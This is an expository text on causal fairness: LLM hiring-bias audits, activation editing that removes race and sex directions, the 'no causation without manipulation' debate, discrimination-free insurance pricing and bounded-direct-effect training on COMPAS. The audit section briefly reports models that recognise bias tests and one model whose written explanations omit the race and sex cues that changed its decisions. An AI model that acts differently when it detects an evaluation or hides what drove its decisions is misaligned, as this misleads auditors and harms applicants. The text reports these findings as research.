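In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in a pair differed only in name, and the model decided whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. For comparison, Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points in a 2022 field experiment with 108 large American employers.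 Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results disappear after a correction for testing many models. The other four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to shape the behaviour of newer models reversed the bias, but they did not test this explanation.

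In the averages, many decisions favouring white names also cancel out against decisions favouring Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently in 5.8% of pairs, choosing the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, treated them differently in 15% of pairs, but its net gap was only 3 percentage points. A model's decisions can therefore often depend on the name even when the average direct effect is near zero. Some of these differences may be unrelated to race, because two white names might also produce different answers.

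Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They used 111 real résumés from information technology and instructed the models not to discriminate. There was almost no gap when the prompt only described the task. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11 for Mistral Small 24B, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The added text also shifted the results towards women over men, generally by less. Removing the careers page's language about diversity made little difference.

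The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the instructions also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its written explanations never mentioned race or sex.

A more recent audit found almost no effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to two models with public weights (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B) and three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They combined 40 names with 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The models rated Black names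 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, which may be a small real advantage or chance. In rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

| Audit | Who decided | Applications | Racial gap in callbacks or interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Employers, 2001–02 | 4,870 résumés | 3.2 points for white names |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 24,024 pairs | 2.1 points for white names |
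| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | 24,024 pairs per model | From none to 3.0 points for Black names |
| Karvonen and Marks | Mistral Small 24B, with company text | 111 résumés under varied names | 11 points for Black names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models current in 2026 | 480 combinations of profile and name | None detected |

The last two results are compatible because Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with bare prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only minimal prompts. Neither of the 2026 audits repeated the company descriptions, so it is unclear whether the newer models behave better in a realistic setting. Not all recent audits agree on the direction of the bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews one in which hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which recommendations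 favoured white women's names.

Models can also recognise the experiment. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a ranking of four identical profiles with names associated with different races, the models ranked them as tied every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. These ties don't show how a model would rank real applicants, who are never identical. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on sets of profiles that also varied in quality, and rotated the names so that each race had each level of quality equally often.

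A null result could also mean that the model did not connect the name with a race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, asked to infer a user's race from prompts containing Black names, answered "Black" in only 9% to 36% of cases. But a model may register race without stating it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared models' internal states for prompts that differed only in the name. The states differed much more when one name was white and the other Black than when both were associated with the same race. Adding the between-race difference to a model's internal state was also much more effective at turning approvals into denials than adding a same-race difference. The same-race pairs act as a placebo, showing that the result is not just a reaction to any change of name.

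### Removing the effect inside the model

Because instructions not to discriminate had proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks also tried editing the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They worked in four steps:

1. They ran the model on synthetic prompts that signalled different races and recorded the average activations for each group, r₁ and r₀, at each layer.
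2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction u along which the activations for the two groups differ.
3. They computed the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₁·u + r₀·u).
4. When the model then screened a résumé, they replaced every activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

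Since u has length one, v′·u always equals b. If the groups' averages along u were 3 and 1, the edit would set every résumé's component along u to 2 and leave the components perpendicular to u unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B lost less than half a point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who only sends requests to a commercial model cannot use it.

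The edit also affected a path other than names. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network to each résumé. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and of broadly similar standing. The models favoured alumni of the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this preference, even though it had been derived from other prompts. The edit therefore treats the college as a proxy for race, in the sense of Kilbertus and colleagues, and does more than remove the direct effect of the name. A college can also signal prestige or region, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate these from race.

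### What a fixed résumé leaves out

An audit that changes only the name cannot detect an effect that occurs through the rest of the résumé. Suppose an employer calls back 10% of applicants with unbroken employment and 4% of those with a gap, regardless of name. If 30% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants have gaps, the callback rates are 8.2% and 7.0%. The employer's rule produces a difference of 1.2 percentage points between the groups, but the audit would correctly measure a direct effect of zero. The audit would also miss the effect of a preference for schools or writing styles that are more common in one group.

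Holding the résumé fixed is appropriate for enforcing a rule against direct effects. But someone enforcing demographic parity or counterfactual fairness would also need to know how qualifications differ between real applicants and why, and invented résumés contain no information about that.

Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided using membership of minority organisations to signal race because they thought it would convey more than race. Karvonen and Marks made the opposite choice in their college test. Their test includes one path that a name audit leaves out, but makes it harder to say what caused the difference.

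### The objection that race is not a manipulable cause

The results of all these experiments are described as effects of race or sex, which some statisticians consider a mistake. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined a cause as something to which each person could have been exposed or not exposed. By this definition, schooling can cause a student's test score, but race or gender cannot, because these are attributes and not treatments. Holland and Donald Rubin summed up the idea as "no causation without manipulation". Greiner explains in *Causation and Manipulation* that the manipulation may be impractical or unethical, but the analyst must be able to say what it would be.

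Pearl and others reply that a cause doesn't have to be something an experimenter could change. This reply does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Separating direct from indirect effects requires modularity, the assumption that one can change one mechanism in a causal graph without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails for sex and race because many supposed effects of these categories are part of what the categories are.

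Their analogy is religion. A graph might have arrows from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and to a hiring decision. We can easily tell an employer about a particular Catholic who never goes to Mass. But if all Catholics abandoned Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and we would have no reason to expect employers to react to it as before. Similarly, the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments is part of what being a man or a woman means in this society. Asking about the effect of sex with department choice equalised therefore means asking about a different category.

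They also consider an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not like rejecting women, because earlobes have no social significance. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the pattern of expectations and disadvantages attached to sex, which the causal graph places on the indirect paths.

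This is a good argument that a direct effect is not morally important just because it is direct, but a weaker argument against measuring the effect. A researcher could send out photographs with different earlobes and measure the officer's reaction, and the effect would be well defined even though the trait has no social meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can vary such features for individual applicants, which is all a résumé experiment does. Their objection is stronger against claims about a society in which men and women, or Black and white people, no longer differ in their schools and occupations.

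### Perceived race at the moment of decision

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effect of a perceived trait instead of the trait itself. The treatment then occurs when the decision-maker sees a name or a face. Because the decision-maker could have seen a different one, the proposal satisfies "no causation without manipulation", a motto Rubin helped to invent.

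Defining the treatment as the recruiter's perception of race also solves a problem of timing. An applicant's schooling then comes before the treatment, so holding it fixed is ordinary experimental control. If race is instead treated as acting from birth, schooling comes after the treatment, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect. The recruiter also reads the name and the qualifications on the same page, so there is no long gap between them, as there was with university entrance tests.

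The analyst still has to choose the moment at which perceived race counts as the treatment. Suppose a manager gives a Black employee an undeservedly poor appraisal because of race, and a year later a committee decides on promotions from the appraisals alone. The committee's perception of race has no effect on the promotion decision, but the manager's perception at the time of the appraisal does. Greiner and Rubin's approach makes this choice explicit, but the right choice depends on whose conduct is in question.

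Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond to this approach in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024). They ask what a perception of race includes, and cite experiments in which Black names led people to form beliefs about an applicant's social class and criminal record. If these beliefs are part of perceiving race, an experiment measures only some of the effect when it prevents them, for example by stating on every application that the person has no criminal record. But an experiment that allows the beliefs mixes their effect with the effect of race if the two are separate. They argue that researchers often choose between these interpretations based on which reactions they consider discriminatory, then present the result as a purely causal finding.

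This changes how to read the check on social class. If the name Latonya suggests more poverty than an employer would assume of Black applicants in general, the excess comes from the choice of name, and researchers should remove it or test for it. If the employer assumes poverty because the applicant is Black, the assumption results from perceiving race, and subtracting it would understate the effect. Bertrand and Mullainathan make much the same distinction in a footnote. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

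With the perceived-race reply, a name experiment can therefore establish that the employer or model treated the same qualifications differently because of the name. Attributing this difference to race rather than class requires a further argument about what the name conveys. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, offer a compromise by treating race as a collection of elements that researchers can study separately. A name would be one such element. Robins and Richardson similarly suggest splitting A into components that act separately.

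The reply works much less well for the arrow from race to qualifications. Part of that arrow consists of earlier perceptions of race, by teachers or landlords for example, and researchers could in principle study each one at the time it occurred. But a family's inherited wealth can affect a child's schooling without anyone perceiving the child's race. The total effect of race includes such influences, so anyone using a criterion that forbids the total effect, such as counterfactual fairness, still has to explain what it would mean for the same applicant to have been another race from birth.

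## Insurance pricing: why deleting the attribute does not remove its direct effect

Fairness through unawareness means training and running a model without the sensitive attribute A, much as an employer might review résumés with the names removed. Such a model would pass any audit that changed only A, because A is not one of its inputs. European insurers have had a reason to try this since 2012, when EU law stopped them from charging men and women different premiums.

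### The Test-Achats ruling

A 2004 EU directive prohibited insurers from using sex to set different premiums and benefits for individuals. Article 5(2) let member states allow exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Two individuals and the Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged Belgium's version of this exception, according to the case summary by FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. On 1 March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012, because an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. At the time, every member state let insurers use sex to price life insurance.

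The ruling did not cover variables that are merely correlated with sex. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow insurers to keep using these if they are "true risk factors in their own right". A motor insurer may charge more for a larger engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but may not base the price on the driver's size or weight.

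This test settles whether a variable may enter the model, but not how much weight it may have. Suppose that larger engines lead to somewhat higher claims, and that men claim more than women with the same engine. Drivers with larger engines then have higher claims both because of the engine and because more of them are men. A model fitted to data without sex attributes the whole difference to the engine.

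### How a weight absorbs the missing attribute

A linear example shows how large this shift can be. Let A be the customer's group, with half the customers in each, M a legitimate risk factor and Y the cost of claims:

M = βA + noise

Y = αA + γM + noise

Let α = 2, β = 2 and γ = 1. Let the noise in M have variance 1, and let both noise terms be independent of A and of each other. The direct effect of A on Y is α = 2 and the mediated effect is βγ = 2, so the total gap between the groups is 4.

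An insurer that drops A and regresses Y on M alone gets a slope of Cov(M, Y) / Var(M). Since A is evenly split, its variance is 1/4. The covariance of A and M is therefore β/4 = 0.5, and the variance of M is β²/4 + 1 = 2. This gives

slope = γ + α × Cov(A, M) / Var(M) = 1 + 2 × 0.5 / 2 = 1.5.

The true effect of M is 1. The extra 0.5 is the part of A's direct effect absorbed by the coefficient on M, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias. The groups differ by 2 in average M, so the predicted gap is 1.5 × 2 = 3. This is smaller than the total gap of 4 but larger than the legitimate mediated gap of 2.

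The prediction, Ŷ = 0.5 + 1.5M, does not depend directly on A, but the weight on M now includes half of A's direct effect on Y. A customer from group 0 with M = 2 has an expected cost of 2 but gets a prediction of 3.5, because most customers with an M that high belong to group 1. Plecko and Bareinboim's proof that the best score has the same causal effects as Y doesn't apply here, since it assumes that the score uses A. Removing A from the inputs reduces its direct effect on the prediction from 2 to 0 but increases its indirect effect from 2 to 3.

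The predicted gap in this model is βγ + αR², where R² is the share of A's variance that M can predict. Here R² is 0.5, so the predicted gap still includes half the direct effect. If the noise variance in M were only 0.25, R² would be 0.8 and the gap 3.6. The same formula holds for a linear model with many inputs, where R² is the share of A's variance that they predict together. Each added variable can therefore raise R². Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, note that motor insurance sold directly to customers typically uses more than 50 variables.

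A more flexible model doesn't help either. In this example, the best possible prediction from M alone follows a curve instead of a straight line, and its gap is slightly larger, at about 3.1.

The weight on M can also become too small when it absorbs A's direct effect. If α were −2, the direct and mediated effects would cancel, and the total gap would be zero. A model fitted without A would have a slope of 0.5 on M and would predict a gap of 1, which is half the gap that M justifies.

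### Averaging over the attribute

Lindholm and colleagues trace the problem to a set of hidden weights. A model without A still predicts an average of what it would have predicted for each group:

E(Y | m) = Σ E(Y | m, a) × P(a | m)

The sum runs over the values a of the sensitive attribute. The weight P(a | m) is the probability that someone with risk factor m belongs to group a, so the model uses M partly as a clue to A. Their remedy is to replace these weights with fixed ones, P\*(a), that are the same for every customer:

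h(m) = Σ E(Y | m, a) × P\*(a)

The insurer first fits a model that includes A. For each customer, it then computes one prediction for every possible value of A and averages the predictions using the fixed weights. The natural weights are each group's share of all customers.

In the linear example, the full model is 2A + M. For the same customer, it predicts M if A = 0 and M + 2 if A = 1. The average of these two predictions is M + 1, so the slope on M is 1 again.

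| Predictor | Formula | Average in group 0 | Average in group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with A | 2A + M | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Trained without A | 0.5 + 1.5M | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Trained with A, then averaged | 1 + M | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented health insurance portfolio in which women are 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. The table below gives the expected number of claims per policy.

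| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.027 |
| Men | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Price without sex | 0.229 | 0.176 | 0.053 |
| Averaged price | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.016 |

When the insurer ignores sex, the surcharge for smoking is 0.053, about twice what smoking adds to women's claims and seven times what it adds to men's. Most of the surcharge arises because smokers are mainly women, who claim more whether or not they smoke. Averaging reduces the surcharge to 0.016, which is between the amounts smoking adds to women's and men's claims.

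In a second, simulated portfolio, they trained neural networks to predict three kinds of claim without using sex as an input. The network for childbirth claims predicted higher costs for smokers, because 80% of the smokers were women. When they assumed that only 20% of smokers were women, prices calculated without sex understated the cost of smoking.

Averaging over A is also the standard adjustment for confounding of the effect of M on Y, since A affects both. If nothing else confounds M and Y, h(m) is the expected cost when an intervention sets M to m. If the data omit another common cause, such as income, the weight on M will also absorb that cause's effect, and averaging over A won't remove it.

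An insurer doesn't have to drop a variable just because it is correlated with A. Lindholm and colleagues contrast native language, which may predict health claims only because it indicates race, with diabetes, which is more common in some ethnic groups but also expensive to treat. In the full model, which includes race, language would have little or no weight, while diabetes would still have weight for its own effect on claims.

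*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* describes the 2022 paper as the first to define direct and indirect discrimination mathematically, though Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that Pope and Sydnor proposed essentially the same pricing procedure in 2011.

### What averaging leaves in place

The insurance literature uses "indirect discrimination" for the inference of A from other variables, which can be confused with an indirect effect but is not the same thing. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the averaged price as removing "both the direct and indirect causal effects" of the sensitive attribute, but the mediated gap of 2 remains in the linear example. In the smoking example, women account for 44.8% of the insured time and would pay 45.7% of the premiums under the averaged price, because more of them smoke. They would pay 47.8%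 under prices that ignore sex and 53.6% under prices that use it. The averaged price would therefore violate demographic parity, and someone who objects to the mediated path would have to correct for it separately.

Averaging can also leave the insurer with too little money. In the smoking example, the expected number of claims is 112, but the averaged prices cover only 110.77. Lindholm and colleagues suggest several corrections, such as raising every price by the same proportion or changing the fixed weights. Weighting women's predictions by 48.3% instead of 44.8% would eliminate the shortfall. The linear example has no shortfall because A and M have separate, additive effects.

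When the effects are not additive, the choice of weights also affects the surcharge for M. Smoking adds more to women's claims than to men's, so giving women more weight raises the surcharge for smokers. The same difficulty arises in choosing a baseline for the natural direct effect.

The method also requires overlap between the sexes at every level of education, and there is none if one level is "girls' college degree". The insurer can drop the education variable or assume that sex has the same proportional effect at every level, but it can't test that assumption.

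### Induced discrimination

Computer scientists arrived at the same averaging formula in a different way. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) describe absorption as "induced discrimination", which occurs when removing A from a model changes the influence of other variables associated with A. In the linear example, the increase in M's slope from 1 to 1.5 would count as induced discrimination.

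In their own example, some clerks set a loan's interest rate based on the applicant's salary and race, but not the postcode. Race is correlated with postcode and not with salary. If a model is trained on the clerks' decisions with race left out of its inputs, it gives the postcode a weight proportional to its correlation with race. The model then raises the rate for people in certain areas, although the clerks ignored postcode. This resembles redlining, the practice of denying loans to neighbourhoods where minorities live. Training the model with race included and then averaging its predictions over race returns the postcode's weight to zero.

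To detect such changes in more complex models, Grabowicz and colleagues compare each variable's influence before and after the removal of A. They use two measures:

- The marginal direct effect is the average change in the outcome when one variable changes and the others keep the distribution they have in the whole population. For A, this averages the controlled direct effects over everyone's mediators, so there is no need to pick a baseline group. In the second university example, with groups of equal size, it would be −0.10, halfway between the two natural direct effects.
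- SHAP, a widely used tool for explaining models, measures how much a prediction changes when a variable's actual value replaces a random one. It averages this change over all possible subsets of the other variables.

They then look for a predictor that ignores A but preserves the influence of everything else. They prove that the averaged predictor exactly preserves the marginal direct effect of the remaining variables taken together. They also trained versions further to match each variable's influence separately, but these performed about the same as simple averaging in most tests.

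In their first simulation, the outcome depended on A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂. As they increased the correlation between A and X₁, X₁'s influence grew in a model trained without A but stayed near its original level in the averaged model. The averaged model also had a smaller parity gap than the model without A, even though it was not designed to reduce that gap.

The second simulation contained no discrimination. The outcome depended only on X₂, which was correlated with A. A method that enforced demographic parity gave X₁, which was irrelevant to the outcome, more influence as X₁'s correlation with A increased. The method could then use X₁ as a stand-in for A to offset the group difference in X₂, which improved its accuracy within the parity constraint. An applicant's result would depend on an irrelevant trait only because that trait is more common in one group. Constraints on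 group rates can therefore cause discrimination as well as reduce it.

Grabowicz and colleagues also tested the averaged model on COMPAS and on two datasets about credit and income. The variables most correlated with race or sex had an influence close to what they had in the full model. Most competing fairness methods had smaller parity gaps, but they either used the sensitive attribute or changed the influence of at least one of those variables. The COMPAS test exaggerates the problem, because the researchers deleted 500 records of Black defendants who had not reoffended. They tested only simple logistic models, and they warn that people can manipulate measures like SHAP to make a model look independent of A when it is not.

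### Tuning the derivatives

Averaging over two sexes is easy, but some sensitive attributes, such as age, are continuous, and comparing every pair of values is impractical. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines fairness by how quickly the prediction responds to small changes in each input. If only the direct path from A is forbidden, the derivative of Ŷ with respect to A must be zero, and the derivative of Ŷ with respect to M, which lies on an allowed path, must equal that of the expected outcome. The second condition prevents the model from absorbing A's direct effect into its response to M. In the linear example, the model trained without A meets the first condition but fails the second, because its derivative with respect to M is 1.5 instead of 1.

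They enforce the conditions in two stages. They first train an ordinary neural network on all the variables, including A. They then make a copy and continue training it with a loss that has three parts:

1. the difference between the copy's predictions and the original network's predictions
2. a penalty on the copy's derivative with respect to A
3. a penalty on any difference between the two networks' derivatives with respect to the allowed variables.

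In a simulation, A had a direct effect of −1 on the outcome, while a mediator and another variable correlated with A each had an effect of +1. With only the first two parts of the loss, the copy's derivative with respect to A went to zero, but its derivatives with respect to the other two variables fell from about 1 to about 0.5. Ordinary regression without A on the same equations would give coefficients of 0.4 for the mediator and 0.8 for the other variable. The third part of the loss largely prevented the drop in the copy's derivatives but reduced accuracy somewhat.

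Edström and colleagues also prove that a predictor can meet both conditions only if A and M don't interact. Smoking, for example, adds 0.027 to women's claims and 0.007 to men's, so no single surcharge can equal both. EU law allows for some such cases. The European Commission lets health insurers consider sex when assessing a factor such as a family history of breast cancer, which has different implications for a woman and a man.

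When the conditions conflict, the sizes of the two penalties determine the compromise. Edström and colleagues tested this by making the outcome the product of A, the mediator and the third variable, plus noise. Averaging does badly here because A has a mean of zero, which makes the averaged prediction close to zero for everyone. The tuned network predicted better, but only by keeping some of the forbidden direct effect. In the earlier simulation without interaction, averaging did very well on both conditions.

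On COMPAS, they treated race, sex and age as sensitive, and allowed paths through prior offences and the degree of the charge. The unconstrained network was 69% accurate. When they penalised the direct effect and the distortion of the allowed effects equally, the tuned network was 66% accurate. Its measured direct effect fell from 0.60 to 0.06, and the distortion was 0.05. When they penalised only the direct effect, it fell to zero, but the distortion rose to 0.38 and accuracy was 64%.

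Derivatives are less reliable for attributes with only two values. The tuned network's derivative with respect to race averaged 0.02, but switching the recorded race changed its output by 0.08 on average. A network's output can be nearly flat at 0 and at 1 and still change in between. For these attributes, Edström and colleagues recommend directly penalising the difference between the network's outputs at the two values.

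Their comparison with Lindholm and colleagues also needs some caution. They insert the average value of A into the network, or the most common value if A is binary, whereas Lindholm and colleagues average the predictions over A. The two procedures agree when the prediction is linear in A, as in the simulated outcomes. On COMPAS, however, their version scores every defendant as a Black man of average age, so its accuracy of 63% and distortion of 0.34 are not results for the method Lindholm and colleagues proposed.

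### The need for data on the attribute

All these remedies begin with a model that includes A, which seems to defeat the purpose of unisex pricing. An insurer may also have no data on attributes such as religion.

The finished price, however, doesn't have to depend on the customer's sex. Once the insurer has averaged the model, it needs only M to quote a price, so a man and a woman with the same M pay the same. The Commission's guidelines allow insurers to collect, store and use data on sex for aggregate purposes, such as calculating reserves and monitoring the mix of customers, provided that individuals' premiums and benefits don't differ as a result. Averaging, which the guidelines don't discuss, appears to meet this condition, but a tuned network that keeps a small direct effect of sex would not.

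Refusing to collect A also makes absorption harder to find. In the linear example, an insurer with records of only M and Y sees a slope of 1.5 and can't tell how much of it is due to M itself. Customers in group 0 with a high M are overcharged whenever the pricing model omits A, but nobody can show this without records of A.

This is a good answer for sex, which insurers usually know, but a weaker one for ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that customers may find questions about these attributes intrusive and answer them untruthfully, and that collecting the answers could face a legal challenge. Since an insurer needs A only to fit the model, it could ask a representative sample of customers instead of all of them, but its estimates would be less precise.

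The insurer can also collect deliberately unreliable answers, as in the privatised attributes of the 2025 paper's title. In a simple scheme, a device reverses each customer's answer with a known probability of 20%. If 70% of the customers belong to a group, about 62% of the recorded answers will indicate membership (0.8 × 70% plus 0.2 × 30%). The insurer can work backwards from 62% to 70% without knowing whether any particular answer is true, and can correct each group's average claims in a similar way. Stronger privacy requires more reversals, which increase the number of customers the insurer needs to separate A's effect from M's.

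## Recidivism prediction: training under a bound on the direct effect

The averaging method from insurance corrects a model after fitting it. A developer can also restrict the fitting to models that keep the sensitive attribute's direct effect within a set limit. Nabi and Shpitser proposed this in 2018 and tested it on COMPAS, the commercial score for the risk of reoffending.

### The Broward County data

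Courts across the United States use COMPAS, a scoring tool developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, for more than 11,000 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The scores run from 1 to 10. The data also include each defendant's age, gender, race and prior convictions, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

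In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk. These error rates don't show whether race affected the scores directly or through the defendants' criminal records.

In Nabi and Shpitser's graph, A is race (0 for white, 1 for Black, with other groups left out), M is prior convictions, C is age and gender, and Y is reoffending. Race affects reoffending directly and through prior convictions. For illustration, Nabi and Shpitser assumed that the path through prior convictions was fair and prohibited only the direct effect.

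Y here is whether a defendant is recorded as reoffending, whereas in the admissions and hiring examples it is a decision. A direct effect of race on Y means that Black and white defendants of the same age and gender, with the same prior convictions, have different recorded rates of reoffending. The reasons lie outside the graph, and might include employment or how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. A model trained on Y would learn this difference and apply it to new defendants.

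### Fitting within the bounds

Nabi and Shpitser's method has four steps:

1. Choose the forbidden effect, here the natural direct effect (NDE) of race.
2. Choose an estimator, which is a formula for computing the effect from the data and the fitted model, and set a lower and an upper bound.
3. Maximise the likelihood within the bounds. The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the recorded data, and ordinary fitting looks for the model that makes it largest. Here the search is limited to models whose estimated effect lies within the bounds.
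4. Predict the outcome for new defendants using only the variables whose distribution step 3 did not alter, and average over the others.

If θ stands for the model's parameters, step 3 is to maximise L(θ) subject to ε₁ ≤ NDE(θ) ≤ ε₂.

The last step is needed because new defendants come from the real world, while the fitted model describes a hypothetical "fair world" that resembles the real one as closely as the bounds allow. If the search has changed how common prior convictions are in each group, a real defendant's record no longer fits the model, and the bound on the direct effect may not hold for the predictions. The method therefore replaces the record with an average over the records the fair world would produce.

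Bounding the direct effect does not prevent absorption. In a linear model, the NDE is the coefficient on A, and Nabi and Shpitser note that fixing it at zero is the same as dropping A from the regression. The weight on M would then absorb part of the direct effect, as in the insurance example.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, solve this problem by also constraining the allowed paths. A's effect on the prediction along each allowed path must equal its effect on Y along the same path, so the weight on M can't grow in this way. They enforce the constraints with a penalty and look for the smallest penalty at which the model satisfies them on held-out data.

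### The 2018 results

For COMPAS, Nabi and Shpitser used Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a method that sums many small decision trees and samples many plausible models. They rejected every sampled model whose direct effect fell outside the bounds. Their estimator required only models of race and reoffending, and they treated race as randomly assigned, so the search changed only the model of reoffending. Under step 4, the predictor could therefore keep using each defendant's race and record.

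Without the constraint, the NDE was 1.3 on the odds-ratio scale, where 1 means no effect. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For a white defendant with a 40% risk of reoffending, multiplying the odds by 1.3 raises the risk to 46%. Nabi and Shpitser constrained the NDE to between 0.95 and 1.05, which would keep that defendant's risk between about 39% and 41%.

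The unconstrained model classified 67.8% of the test cases correctly, the constrained model 66.4%, and a model without race 64.0%. The paper attributes the larger drop to the loss of an informative variable. But if the constrained model had ignored race at every level of prior convictions, it would have used only prior convictions, age and gender, and could not have beaten the best model based on those variables. Its 2.4-point advantage over the model without race must therefore come from chance, from a poor fit of the model without race, or from some remaining use of race. The last is possible because the bound applies only to an average, in which direct effects of opposite sign can cancel.

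Nabi and Shpitser give no margins of error for these figures. For comparison, in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) put the accuracy of COMPAS itself at around 65%, about as accurate as people with no expertise in criminal justice.

### A direct effect for a score that does not use race

Nabi and Shpitser also tried to measure discrimination in Northpointe's score. They did not have its formula or all of its inputs, which include family history and social status, so they trained a model that used prior convictions, age and gender to predict whether a defendant's score was high. They left out race because Northpointe does not use it. They then estimated the NDE of race in a larger model of all the variables, requiring only that it agree with the race-blind model once race was averaged out. The estimate was 2.1, and they concluded that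 Northpointe's model was probably "severely discriminatory".

This number can't mean that the formula responds to race. If the score depended only on prior convictions, age and gender, changing a defendant's race while holding those fixed wouldn't change the score, so the NDE would be exactly 1. Nabi and Shpitser's weaker requirement fixed the average result for people with the same prior convictions, age and gender, but allowed results to differ between Black and white people among them.

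An unrecorded input could produce such a difference. Suppose the score is high for all defendants with a close relative in prison, and only for them. Among 30-year-old men with two convictions, 50% of the Black defendants and 32% of the white defendants have such a relative. Their odds of a high score are 1 and 0.47, a ratio of 2.1, even though the score never uses race. The effect counts as direct only because the graph has no variable for relatives in prison.

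The 2.1 figure is therefore better read as the effect of race along every path except the one through prior convictions. It would justify the charge of severe discrimination if all those paths were unacceptable. A court might well object to scoring people on their relatives, but it would need to know which inputs produced the difference.

### Three estimators of the direct effect

The bound in step 3 applies to an estimate of the direct effect, so whether the training works can depend on the estimator. Nabi and Shpitser compare three estimators.

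The plug-in estimator applies the mediation formula to fitted models of the outcome and the mediator. If either model is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

The inverse-probability-weighted estimator needs no model of the outcome. It compares recorded outcomes, but gives Black defendants weights that make their prior convictions match the distribution expected had they been white. Suppose that, among defendants of a given age and gender, 30% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants have many convictions. Each Black defendant with many convictions then counts as 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 of a person, and each with few counts as 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The full estimator also corrects for differences in age and gender. It is the average over all defendants of

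A × Y × P(M | A=0, C) / (P(A=1 | C) × P(M | A=1, C)) − (1 − A) × Y / P(A=0 | C).

The triply robust estimator uses fitted models of race, the mediator and the outcome. It starts from the plug-in estimate and uses weights to correct the models' errors. In large samples, it gives the right answer if any two of the three models are correct.

| Estimator | Models that must be correct | What the predictor may use |
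|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Outcome and mediator | Race, age and gender |
| Inverse-probability-weighted | Race and mediator | Age and gender |
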